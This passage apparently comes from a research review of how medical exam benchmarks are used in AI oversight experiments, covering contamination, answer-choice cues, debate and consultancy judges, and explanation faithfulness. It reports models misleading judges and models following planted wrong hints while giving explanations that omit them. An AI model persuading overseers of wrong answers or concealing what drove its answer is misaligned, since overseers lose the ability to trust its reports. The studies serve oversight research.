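Weak models may also make mistakes that are easier to catch. A medical expert on Liévin and colleagues' team read 50 explanations that InstructGPT, a 2022 model, had written for MedQA questions. In half of the 34 that led to a wrong answer, the model misread the question or its context, and in 47% it never narrowed the options down to one. A layperson could notice either fault. GPT-4's wrong answers were harder to spot, and doctors working alone accepted more than half of them in Adversarial MedQA. The comparison is rough because the questions in that set were unusually difficult. Still, a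 protocol tested only on easily caught mistakes could look much better than it is. Today's small models may write more fluently than InstructGPT did, so researchers should check a sample of their mistakes before relying on these models.

A model's persuasiveness also changes with its strength. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, stronger consultants misled the judges more, so consultancy would have looked safer in a test that used only weak ones.

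*Safetywashing* found that models' scores on the oversight datasets GPQA and QuALITY closely follow their general capability. The same is probably true of MedQA, since the four best models on it are also the four best on MedMCQA and MedBullets. If a newer model judges medical answers more accurately than an older one, it may simply know more medicine. To attribute an improvement to the oversight protocol, an experimenter has to compare results with and without it, keeping the overseer and the supervised model the same.

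Researchers could test whether results carry over by running one protocol on a series of increasingly strong pairs. They would use the weaker pairs to predict how many mistakes an overseer will catch in the next pair, then check the prediction. Models that score from 67% to about 90% on MedQA would suit the lower part of the series. Above that, each prediction would be based on only a few dozen mistakes, and some of those would be errors in the answer key, so the strongest pairs would need harder questions.

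## When the model has already seen the question

A model can also score well on an exam because its training data contained the questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. MedQA and MedMCQA have been public for years, so any current model could have been trained on both. Contamination is hard for anyone but the model's developer to measure, and its effect on an oversight experiment depends on whether the supervised model or the overseer has memorized the answers.

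### How exam questions get into training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where preparation websites publish questions with their answers, students discuss them, and anyone can download the datasets. The MedBullets questions were public too. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected them for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* through links that the preparation site had posted on X.

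Some developers also train on exam questions deliberately. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on the training questions in MedQA and MedMCQA. The version with the best MedQA score was fine-tuned on MedQA alone. Such training is legitimate because the test questions are separate, but it means the model has been trained on thousands of questions from the same websites.

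In *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) created more practice material for their Meerkat models. They gave GPT-4 passages from medical textbooks, each with three MedQA questions as examples, and had it write about 78,000 new questions with worked answers.

Training questions from one dataset can also be test questions in another. *MedPsy* (2026), which introduces a family of small medical models, reports that some MedQA training questions appeared in the test set of MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues' harder exam. A developer who trains a model on MedQA could therefore contaminate its MedXpertQA results without meaning to. In this case, removing the overlapping questions barely changed any model's score.

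What the model gains depends on what it read. With the swollen-lips question, there are three possibilities:

- The model read the question without the key, perhaps on a page that hides the answers. It may recognise the case, but it still has to work out the answer.
- The model read the question with the key. It may choose bradykinin because it remembers that answer, and might choose it again if someone changed the case to an allergic reaction.
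- The model read in a textbook that drugs like lisinopril can cause swelling through bradykinin. This isn't contamination. Doctors learn the fact in the same way, and the model can apply it to a new patient.

Remembering a key inflates a score the most, but researchers often can't tell it apart from the other two. Extra training on medical text can also make models recite sources word for word. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) compared Meditron 7B, which had this training, with Llama 2, the model it was built from. On clinical guidelines, Meditron reproduced 30-token stretches (a token is a word or part of one) in 10.48% of cases and Llama 2 in 1.23%. Reciting a guideline is memorisation, but it can also be a good way to answer a new question.

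### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search the training data for the questions. Singhal and colleagues did this for the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. They counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any training document.

| Dataset | Questions that overlap | Accuracy with overlap | Accuracy without overlap |
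|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 75.0% | 70.5% |

With only 12 overlapping questions, the MedQA result could easily be due to chance. The MedMCQA gap of 4.6 points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 7.7. Even if contamination caused the whole gap, it would add only about one point to the overall score, because the gap applies to about a fifth of the questions.

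The rule probably misses many copies of MedQA questions. In a question of 800 characters, one changed word near the middle leaves two matching stretches of about 400 characters, both too short to count. When Singhal and colleagues lowered the threshold to 120 characters, the overlap in MedQA rose to 11.15%. But short matches can also be stock phrases. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which introduces another medical model, describes a search for training and test texts with similar meanings. The search flagged 12 pairs, eight of which shared only generic wording such as the opening description of a patient.

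Singhal and colleagues also could not determine how often the correct answer appeared alongside a question, because they searched for the questions without their options or answers. They left these out because websites format them differently. They suggest that counting only questions with visible answers would lower the overlap but might reveal a larger difference in accuracy.

Most researchers can't run this test because they don't have the training data of the models they use. Those who fine-tune somebody else's model can check only the data they add. *MedAgent-R1* reports that 0.12% of eight-word sequences overlapped with MedQA, but the check covered only the fine-tuning data, and the original model may already have been trained on the test questions.

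### Asking the model to recite

Without access to a model's training data, researchers can still test whether the model can reproduce a question. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely GPT-4's attempts to regenerate test items matched the originals. GPT-4 produced a 99% match 17% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading comprehension questions, but never reached a 50% match on the official USMLE practice material.

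Nori and colleagues note that a close match is good evidence that the model memorised the text, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the text was absent from training. The official material they used was behind a paywall, so the result is weak evidence about MedQA, whose questions came from preparation websites.

A common version of the test gives the model the first half of a text and compares its continuation with the real second half. *MedFact* (2025), a fact-checking test built from Chinese medical texts, reports almost no overlap for any of the models tested and treats this as strong evidence that they had never seen the material. That conclusion is too strong, because a model may be able to link a case to its answer without being able to write out the case, just as people often recognise a question they couldn't recite.

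Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the half-question test on twelve current models with 180 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. In one condition they named the dataset and asked for the exact wording, and in the other they asked only for the rest of a medical exam question. The average similarity was almost identical in the two conditions, at 22.4 and 22.3 out of 100, although naming the dataset should help a model that has memorised it. Only 10 of the 2,160 continuations in the first condition were nearly word for word. Current models therefore seem to recite very little of these exams, at least when asked in this way.

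Hiding one option requires the model to recite less. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an earlier study by Deng and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced a hidden wrong option from MMLU word for word 57% of the time. The precise wording of a wrong option is harder to guess than a right answer, which a model can often work out from the question.

### Rebuilding a question from its choices

In the most extensive recent experiment, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each of the twelve models only the four answer options from 2,576 questions and had it write the question each set belonged to. They told the models the type of exam but not the topic, and asked for a short question without invented patient details. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each new question asked for the same thing as the original.

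Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions, 26.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest, 9.3%. Every model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct. These are five of the twelve, with accuracy measured in the ordinary multiple-choice format:

| Model | Questions reconstructed | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% |
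| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.2% | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% |

The gap averaged 7.4 points across all twelve models. It grew to 14.5 points when the models had to answer without seeing the options, which made every model much less accurate. Models with higher exam scores also reconstructed more questions, with a correlation of 0.87.

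This looks like contamination, but strong models are also better at guessing what a question was about. The swollen-lips question is invented, so no model can have memorised it, but someone who knows pharmacology and sees only the options "histamine, bradykinin, thromboxane A2, leukotriene B4" might well guess that it concerns swelling caused by a blood pressure drug. Options such as "reassurance", "blood test", "CT scan" and "surgery" would fit thousands of cases, so reconstructing a question from them would be much better evidence of memory. However, a model that remembered only the answer to that question would probably fail this test.

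To see how much guesswork was involved, Nananukul and Kejriwal had two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither found a reconstruction that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. That is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems, because the prompt had told the models to leave patient details out of their reconstructions, and those are the details that would reveal memorization.

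The judge seems reliable because it accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases of real questions and none of 156 deliberate mismatches. So the reconstructions probably ask for the same thing as the originals, but the judge's results don't show how the models produced them.

The accuracy gap could also arise without contamination, since an easy question may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing different models on the same question. Models that had reconstructed a question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than those that hadn't (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference). This counts against the idea that reconstruction reveals which models remember a question, but it doesn't rule out contamination that all the models share. If a question is on many websites, all the developers may have collected it, and comparing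 models on that question would hide the effect.

The gap is wider without the answer options (14.5 points rather than 7.4), but that isn't strong evidence of memory either. With the options, average accuracy was 88.4% on reconstructed questions and 81.0% on the others. Without them, it was 62.9% and 48.4%. In both formats, the odds of a right answer were about 1.8 times as high on the reconstructed questions. The gap in points is smaller with the options mainly because scores are already close to 100%.

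About 72% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's correct answers were on questions it could not reconstruct. Its accuracy on those questions was 88.0%, 1.6 points below its accuracy on all 2,576. If the model had never seen the questions it could not reconstruct, contamination would have added less than two points to its score. But a model can remember the answer to a question without being able to reconstruct the question, so contamination may have added more. Still, these results make it hard to argue that reconstructable questions account for most of the score.

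The larger models' advantage over smaller ones doesn't seem to come from having already seen the questions either. In all six pairs of models from the same developer, the larger model reconstructed a smaller share of the questions that only it had answered correctly than of the questions overall, by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

### Are the MedBullets questions newer or just harder?

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. Researchers can therefore compare old and new questions instead of inspecting the training data, provided both sets are equally difficult.

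*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) compared its model's accuracy on older and newer case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found it similar. About 17% of the reports overlapped with the model's training data, none of them from 2022 or 2023. *MedAgent-R1* compares its model's average of 75.1% on existing tests with 73.0% on 100 questions newly written by physicians, and concludes that memorisation did not inflate the scores. But with 100 questions, the margin of error is about nine points, so memorisation could still have inflated the scores substantially.

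MedBullets offers a closer comparison for MedQA. Its questions became public between April 2022 and December 2023, while the MedQA questions date from March 2021 or earlier, and no question is in both. All but one of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested scored lower on MedBullets. MedBullets contains only questions for Steps 2 and 3, so they also checked whether MedQA's Step 1 questions made it easier:

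| Model | MedQA, Step 1 | MedQA, Steps 2 and 3 | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.6% | 78.1% | 68.5% |
| Meerkat 7B | 62.7% | 65.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.8% | 54.6% | 46.1% |

The Step 1 questions do not explain the difference, because GPT-4 still scored 13 points lower than it did on MedQA questions for the same Steps. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty to the questions being newer. That is plausible for GPT-4, since they used a version from June 2023 and the site was still posting questions that December.

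The scores from 2026 make newness a less convincing explanation. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested came out in July 2024 or later, so all of them could have trained on the MedBullets questions, but every one did worse on MedBullets than on MedQA. In 2024, GPT-4's error rate on MedBullets was about 1.6 times its rate on MedQA. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it was about twice as high (10.9% compared with 5.3%). If newness were the main cause, the difference should have shrunk by now.

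The leading models also reconstructed similar shares of MedBullets and MedQA questions (29.4% and 30.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus). To the extent that reconstruction measures familiarity, the models are about equally familiar with both sets. Nearly all MedBullets questions require several steps of reasoning, compared with about two-thirds of MedQA questions, so greater difficulty is probably the main reason for today's gap.

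Contamination may still contribute, because people have copied MedQA far more often and models have been trained on thousands of similar questions. A cleaner test would compare old and new questions from the same website and USMLE Step, after doctors had rated their difficulty.

### What a remembered answer does to an oversight experiment

Research on contamination has focused on models that answer questions. No one seems to have published a measurement of how contamination changes an overseer's verdicts, but simple examples can show the likely direction of the effect.

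A model acting as the judge scores higher if it remembers the answer key. Suppose the supervised model is right on 75% of questions. The judge gives the right verdict 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time after a debate, which is still worse than the 75% it would get by accepting every answer. Now suppose the judge remembers the key to a quarter of the questions and always gets those right. Its scores rise to 70% alone and 77.5% after a debate. The debate now appears to beat accepting every answer, although the judge is no better at judging arguments.

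In the same example, the measured benefit of the debate falls from 10 points to 7.5, because the debate can't improve the judge's score on questions it has memorized. Contamination of the judge therefore biases its score upwards but can bias a comparison with the unaided judge downwards. It could instead bias the comparison upwards if the debate helps the judge recall memorized answers, for example because one debater repeats the keyed answer in its original wording.

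If the supervised model has memorized the answers, it makes fewer mistakes, and an overseer who trusts it scores higher. Comparing the overseer with the deference baseline removes this bias, since the baseline rises by the same amount. But the high score would be a poor guide to performance on new patients' cases, which have no answer key to memorize. Adversarial MedQA is partly protected from this problem because GPT-4 had answered most of its questions wrongly.

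A memorized answer may also come with an invented justification. A model could choose SOD1 for the man with the weak arm and leg because it memorized the answer key, then give a false account of his symptoms. Scoring only the verdict raises an overseer's score if they believe the false account and accept the answer, and lowers it if they notice the mistake and reject the answer. Having experts check the reasoning, as in *FindTheFlaws*, would reveal both biases.

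Human participants can find the answer key by searching for the question's text, which also inflates their scores. Real supervisors will have internet access too, but no website will have the answer for a real patient's exact case. Recchia and colleagues took precautions against such searches, and the doctors' low scores on Adversarial MedQA suggest that few of them found the keys despite having internet access.

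In weak-to-strong training, the bias is probably upwards as well. In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model scored 75% and 90%, so the performance gap recovered was 0.5. If the strong model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test questions and retains them through both kinds of training, its scores become 80% and 92%. The performance gap recovered rises to 20/32, or about 0.63, even though the model has learned nothing more from its supervisor.

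Experimenters can limit the effect of a judge's memory by having it answer every question alone first, then reporting results separately for the questions it got wrong. They don't need to know whether a correct answer came from memory or from medical knowledge, because the judge didn't need help either way. Doctors would have to check the missed questions for errors in the answer key before results are reported.

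## What the answer choices give away

The answer choices make a question easier, even if no model has memorised it, because the right answer is among them. A doctor seeing a real patient has no such list. In an oversight experiment, the list helps both the model that answers the question and the overseer who judges the answer.

### How a list helps

The simplest benefit is the chance of a lucky guess. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *n* choices on the rest, its expected score is

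*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four choices, 68% with five and 64% with ten. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that every model did worse as they increased the number of choices in MedQA questions. Guessing alone would produce some decline, so the result doesn't prove that the models use the choices for anything more sophisticated than guessing.

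A guesser can also do better than chance by always choosing A. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that A is the correct answer to 27.7% of MedQA's test questions and 32.2% of MedMCQA's validation questions.

Ruling out choices helps more. In the MedQA question about the man with a weak arm and leg, a candidate who has never heard of SOD1 might still rule out the SMN1 mutation and the viral infection. Eliminating two of the five choices raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 33%. Doctors also rule out diagnoses, but they have to think of the possible diagnoses themselves, while the exam lists them.

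The wording of the choices can also give the answer away. Question writers often qualify the correct choice so that nobody can dispute it, which can make it the longest. They may use "always" or "never" in distractors, which makes them easy to reject. Editors of official USMLE questions remove such clues, but most questions in MedQA and MedMCQA did not go through that process.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these clues on models, using medical questions with images rather than MedQA questions. In 306 of the questions, the correct choice was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. After a language model edited the choices to remove this difference while keeping the same answer, average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Removing absolute or otherwise conspicuous wording from the distractors in another 101 questions lowered it by 3.5 points.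 Some of the edits may also have made the distractors more plausible. The researchers chose questions with these clues, so the effect on a whole dataset would be smaller.

Cocchieri and colleagues tested how much models can infer from the answer choices by hiding the questions. Given only the four choices, GPT-5-mini picked the keyed answer to 44% of MedQA questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B each picked it for 39%. On MedMCQA, the three models scored between 37% and 41%. By the formula above, a model would score 44% if the choices alone revealed the answer to a quarter of the questions and it guessed on the rest.

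These models may have recognised some of the lists from training. Griot and colleagues avoided that problem by using questions about an invented organ. Nobody can have learned facts about an organ that doesn't exist, so success on these questions must come from something other than medical knowledge. Cocchieri and colleagues cite work by Griot's group as evidence that multiple-choice tests can reward elimination and the use of statistical patterns.

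### Taking the right answer off the list

The right answer is also always among the choices, so a candidate who finds three of four choices unconvincing can pick the fourth without any positive reason to believe it.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models depend on this guarantee. They replaced the correct choice in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. A model that had worked out the original answer should notice that it was missing. According to Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, accuracy fell substantially in every model that Bedi and colleagues tested.

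Cocchieri and colleagues made nearly the same change to 1,259 MedQA questions. They also asked each question without choices, which gives a useful comparison:

| Model | Ordinary choices | Correct choice replaced by "none" | No choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.8% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 58.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 41.7% | 83.1% |
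| MedGemma 4B | 65.7% | 4.7% | 73.0% |

MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, scored far below the 25% expected from guessing. It almost always chose one of the three wrong answers, although its instructions explained when to choose "none".

Bedi and colleagues asked whether models reason through a case or match patterns. Lack of knowledge can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because most of these models could produce an acceptable answer when given no choices, yet still picked a wrong answer from a list that lacked the right one. They seem to choose as if the list must contain the right answer, as it does in nearly every exam question they could have trained on.

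The "none" version also changes what the question requires. If a question asks for the best next step and the best one is missing, a doctor could reasonably choose the second best instead of "none", so some of the models' errors are probably defensible.

An overseer who relies on the guarantee that one option is right will have the same problem. People who learn to judge medical answers in an experiment with that guarantee get no practice at recognising when every option is wrong.

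### The same questions without their choices

In the largest recent test of this kind, Nananukul and Kejriwal asked their twelve models the same 2,576 exam questions with and without the choices. Without the choices, each model wrote its own answer, and a grading model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether that answer had the same meaning as the text of the keyed choice.

Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model dropped by between 24 and 40 points. The mean fell from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA and from 78.0% to 49.6% on MedBullets. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the choices rather than medical knowledge.

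The loss of lucky guesses explains some of the fall. If the models had guessed at random on every question they couldn't otherwise answer, their average of 82.3% would mean that they could answer about 76% of the questions without guessing, so guessing would account for about six of the 31 points.

Some questions also can't be properly answered without their choices. Without them, "Which of the following is not a feature of this disease?" has countless correct answers. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions as open ones and discard those that depended on their choices. It discarded only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, but more than a quarter of the 4,183 in MedMCQA's validation set. If the same shares of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions were unanswerable without choices, and the models got all of those wrong, this would explain about nine of the 31 points. The estimate leaves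 out MedBullets and overlaps with the estimate for guessing, so the two can't be added.

Other questions make sense without the answer choices but don't lead to the keyed answer. In the SOD1 question, a doctor who wrote "degeneration of the motor neurones" would be right, but a grader comparing that with the key would mark it wrong.

### How much depends on the grader

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's checks, their grader accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the keyed choice word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong choice. A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 verdicts, including 25 rejections, and agreed with every rejection. With a sample that small, as many as 11% of the grader's rejections could still be mistaken, which would explain five or six points of the fall.

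These checks test whether the grader applied its rule correctly, but a different rule can give a very different result. Cocchieri and colleagues had one model, Qwen3-32B, match each free-text answer to one of the original choices. If nothing matched clearly, a second model decided whether the answer was nevertheless right. Three models took part in both studies, which allows a direct comparison:

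| Model and dataset | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with choices | Without | Cocchieri and colleagues: with choices | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedQA | 90.6% | 68.2% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.3% | 62.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| MedGemma 4B, MedQA | 85.5% | 43.1% | 65.7% | 73.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedMCQA | 75.5% | 42.4% | 76.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 68.8% | 34.5% | 70.8% | 65.2% |

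The two GPT-OSS models lost 22 or 23 points on MedQA in one study and about two in the other. Discarded questions can't explain the difference, because Cocchieri and colleagues kept almost 99% of MedQA.

The matching rule is a more likely explanation. Suppose a model answers that "a kinin" caused the patient's swollen lips. Bradykinin is the only kinin among the four choices, so a grader that picks the closest choice would give the model credit. A grader that saw only the word "bradykinin" might find the answer too vague. Cocchieri and colleagues' grader sees all the choices, so the list still helps the model, but only after it has answered.

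The grader may also contribute its own knowledge. MedGemma 4B and the other small models in Cocchieri and colleagues' study scored higher without choices than with them. The researchers conclude that distractors confuse small models. They may be right, but the grader, Qwen3-32B, is much larger than these models and might have matched some vague answers to the choice it could identify as correct. People who checked 300 of the pipeline's matches agreed with 95.5% of them, which limits how often this could have happened.

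The models may also have reasoned less in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test without choices. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with choices and 180 without, counting both the prompt and the answer. Four short choices can't account for that difference, so either the multiple-choice prompt was much longer or the model wrote much less without choices. If the prompt includes a long patient case, 180 tokens leave little room for reasoning.

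The two MedGemma models lost the most accuracy without the choices, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models depend more on the choices, but brief answers could also explain those losses. Another reason for caution is that MedGemma 4B scored unusually high with choices, 20 points above its score in the other study. Short answers don't explain every loss, though, since Qwen 3.7 Plus still used nearly 2,000 tokens per question without choices and its accuracy fell by 29 points.

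For the GPT-OSS models, the fall of 22 to 34 points in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test is best read as a high estimate of how much the choices help, and the fall of two to seven points in Cocchieri and colleagues' test as a low one, because their grader used the choices. Neither study gives a precise figure for how well these models answer open medical questions.

### Picking between two answers or finding a mistake

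Debate usually narrows an exam question's answer choices further, to two, because the experimenter assigns one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The overseer then chooses between two prepared answers, knowing that one of them is right.

With two answer choices, guessing scores 50% on average, so an overseer who scores 70% may have understood only 40% of the debates and guessed on the rest.

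The swollen-lips question, about a man who takes lisinopril and has no itching or hives, illustrates the difference. In a debate, the overseer might read two arguments:

- Histamine is responsible. Sudden swelling of the lips and tongue is typical of an allergic reaction, and not every allergic reaction causes hives.
- Bradykinin is responsible. Lisinopril blocks an enzyme that breaks it down, and an allergic reaction would probably have caused itching or hives.

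A lay overseer can make some progress here without knowing what bradykinin is. One argument accounts for both the drug and the missing hives, while the other has to explain away the missing hives and never mentions the drug.

Suppose someone asks a model the same question without the choices, and it answers that the man is having an allergic reaction, probably to something he ate. The answer recommends an antihistamine, because histamine has supposedly made his blood vessels leak, and tells him to continue his usual medicines. The overseer has to judge this answer without any mention of bradykinin or any hint that lisinopril matters. The most dangerous part is the advice to keep taking lisinopril, which the exam question doesn't ask about.

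In the debate, the second argument exists only because the experimenter looked up the key and told a model to defend it. Nobody can look up the answer for a real patient, so an opposing model would have to think of bradykinin itself, and it might make the same mistake as the first model or suggest another wrong answer. An experiment that always includes the key leaves out this difficulty and measures how well an overseer can choose once somebody has found the right answer.

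The wrong side of the debate may be unrealistic too. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, about a quarter of the correct free-text answers repeated the keyed choice word for word, but only about 3% of the wrong ones repeated a distractor. If models that give the same answer as a printed choice are equally likely to use its exact wording whether they are right or wrong, only about one wrong answer in eight matched a distractor in meaning. The estimate is rough, and a looser grader would find more matches, but it suggests the distractors are a poor sample of the mistakes models make on their own.

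Bowman and colleagues suggested that non-clinicians could guard against a model's mistakes by accepting only answers it gives consistently. Cocchieri and colleagues' data allow a rough test. Besides the "none" version, they asked each question in six forms, for example with Roman numerals instead of letters, or without choices. GPT-5-mini gave consistent answers to 86.7% of MedQA questions and was right in all six forms on 81.9%. About 94% of its consistent answers were therefore right, which is almost exactly its ordinary score. Checking for consistency would have rejected many right answers and accepted most of the wrong ones. Some of the consistent answers marked wrong may reflect errors in the answer key, and the figures depend on how the graders matched free-text answers.

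### A right letter with the wrong explanation

Answers are scored only on the letter chosen, not the argument for it, so a model or an overseer can get full marks with a bad explanation. But an overseer who reads the model's explanation usually hopes to learn why the model chose that answer.

Afolabi and colleagues tested whether such explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what led to the answer. They gave three models 100 five-choice questions from MedQA's test set. With no interference, ChatGPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly (95% confidence interval 85–96%), Claude 4.1 Opus 86% (78–91%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89% (81–94%).

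In the first experiment, each model gave up to five steps of reasoning and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. Afolabi and colleagues then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They take this as a sign that many of the stated reasons did not determine the answer.

But exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question in the study describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large bubbles containing microbes in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. If the words "silver hair" were removed, a doctor would probably still reach that answer from the other clues and the list of choices, even if the hair had been one of the doctor's original reasons for choosing it. The low figure is therefore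 weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing evidence helped more than it harmed. They subtract the rate at which removals corrected wrong answers from the rate at which they spoiled right ones:

| Model | Spoiled minus corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | −0.28 | −0.54 to −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
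| Claude 4.1 Opus | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.09 |

Two of the intervals include zero. The comparison is also lopsided, because ChatGPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to correct and 92 right ones that could become wrong, so correcting a few of the eight produces a high rate. Removing evidence slightly lowered overall accuracy in all three models, by between one and five points.

Another experiment tested whether a pattern in the position of the right answers influenced the models. Before each question, the models saw three examples in which the answer was always B. When B was wrong, they chose it only 1% or 2% of the time, so the pattern had almost no effect.

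The clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from the experiment with hints. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it:

| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 95% interval | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 71–87% | 86% | 17% |
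| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65–82% | 92% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 77–91% | 89% | 15% |

Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, although a wrong hint had changed most of their answers. They gave medical arguments for choices they would probably have rejected without the hint. Afolabi and colleagues used a program to search for mentions of the hint. It could have missed subtle ones, but it is unlikely to have missed most mentions.

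Following the hint is not very surprising, since a student who heard the answer from an examiner might write it down too. For oversight, it matters more that the explanation doesn't mention the hint, because an overseer who saw only the explanation couldn't tell that the model chose its answer because of the hint. Overseers might also supply hints themselves. A layperson who tells the model "I think it's B" could get back a confident argument for B and mistake it for independent support.

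Laypeople may also find it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Both groups were small, and they answered different rating questions.

### Why researchers keep the choices

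Experimenters have good reasons to use multiple-choice questions despite these problems. A program can compare two letters instantly, and anyone who repeats the scoring will get the same result. Scoring by letter also avoids the risk that a persuasive but wrong free-text answer will mislead the grader as well as the overseer.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $105 on roughly 60,000 verdicts from their grading model. Proving that the grader is right is harder, because it takes experts and a decision about how close an answer has to be to the correct one. The results for the GPT-OSS models show how much that decision can matter. The two studies' scores for each model differed by two points or less when the questions included answer choices, but by more than 20 when they didn't. Multiple-choice scores can also disagree between studies, as MedGemma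 4B's did.

In an oversight experiment, a grading model would also add a second fallible judge to the one being tested. If a new protocol raised overseers' scores by five points, the overseers might have improved, or the grader might have become more lenient. Scoring the chosen letter against a correct answer key avoids this ambiguity.

Multiple-choice questions work best for comparing protocols in which the answer choices help overseers equally. If two kinds of debate use the same pairs of answers, the choices are unlikely to explain much of the difference in their results. But if an experimenter compares a debate between two answers with a critique of a single answer, only the debate's overseers know that one of the answers they see is right. Overseers could then be more accurate with debate even if its arguments were no more useful than the critique.

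## How far exam accuracy reflects clinical judgment

An exam supplies a list of answer choices and other things that a clinic doesn't. A protocol that helps overseers catch wrong answers to exam questions may not help them supervise a model that advises on real patients. Whether it does depends partly on how closely exam accuracy tracks the ability to care for patients, and much research assumes that connection. Alaa and colleagues reviewed the 100 most cited recent papers on medical language models and found that 60% tested the models on benchmarks built from medical exams.

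### Doctors' scores and their patients

Doctors with higher exam scores seem to have slightly lower patient death rates. In 2014, Norcini and colleagues studied doctors who had trained abroad and then practised in the United States. Those with worse USMLE scores had more patients die a decade later, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. That paper also links low marks in two British postgraduate exams to later sanctions for misconduct or poor practice.

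Norcini's group later carried out a larger study of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania and more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). The patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic obstructive lung disease. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with about 5.5% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital.

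In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same records with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They estimated a 6% reduction in the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is about one fewer death per 640 patients. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals.

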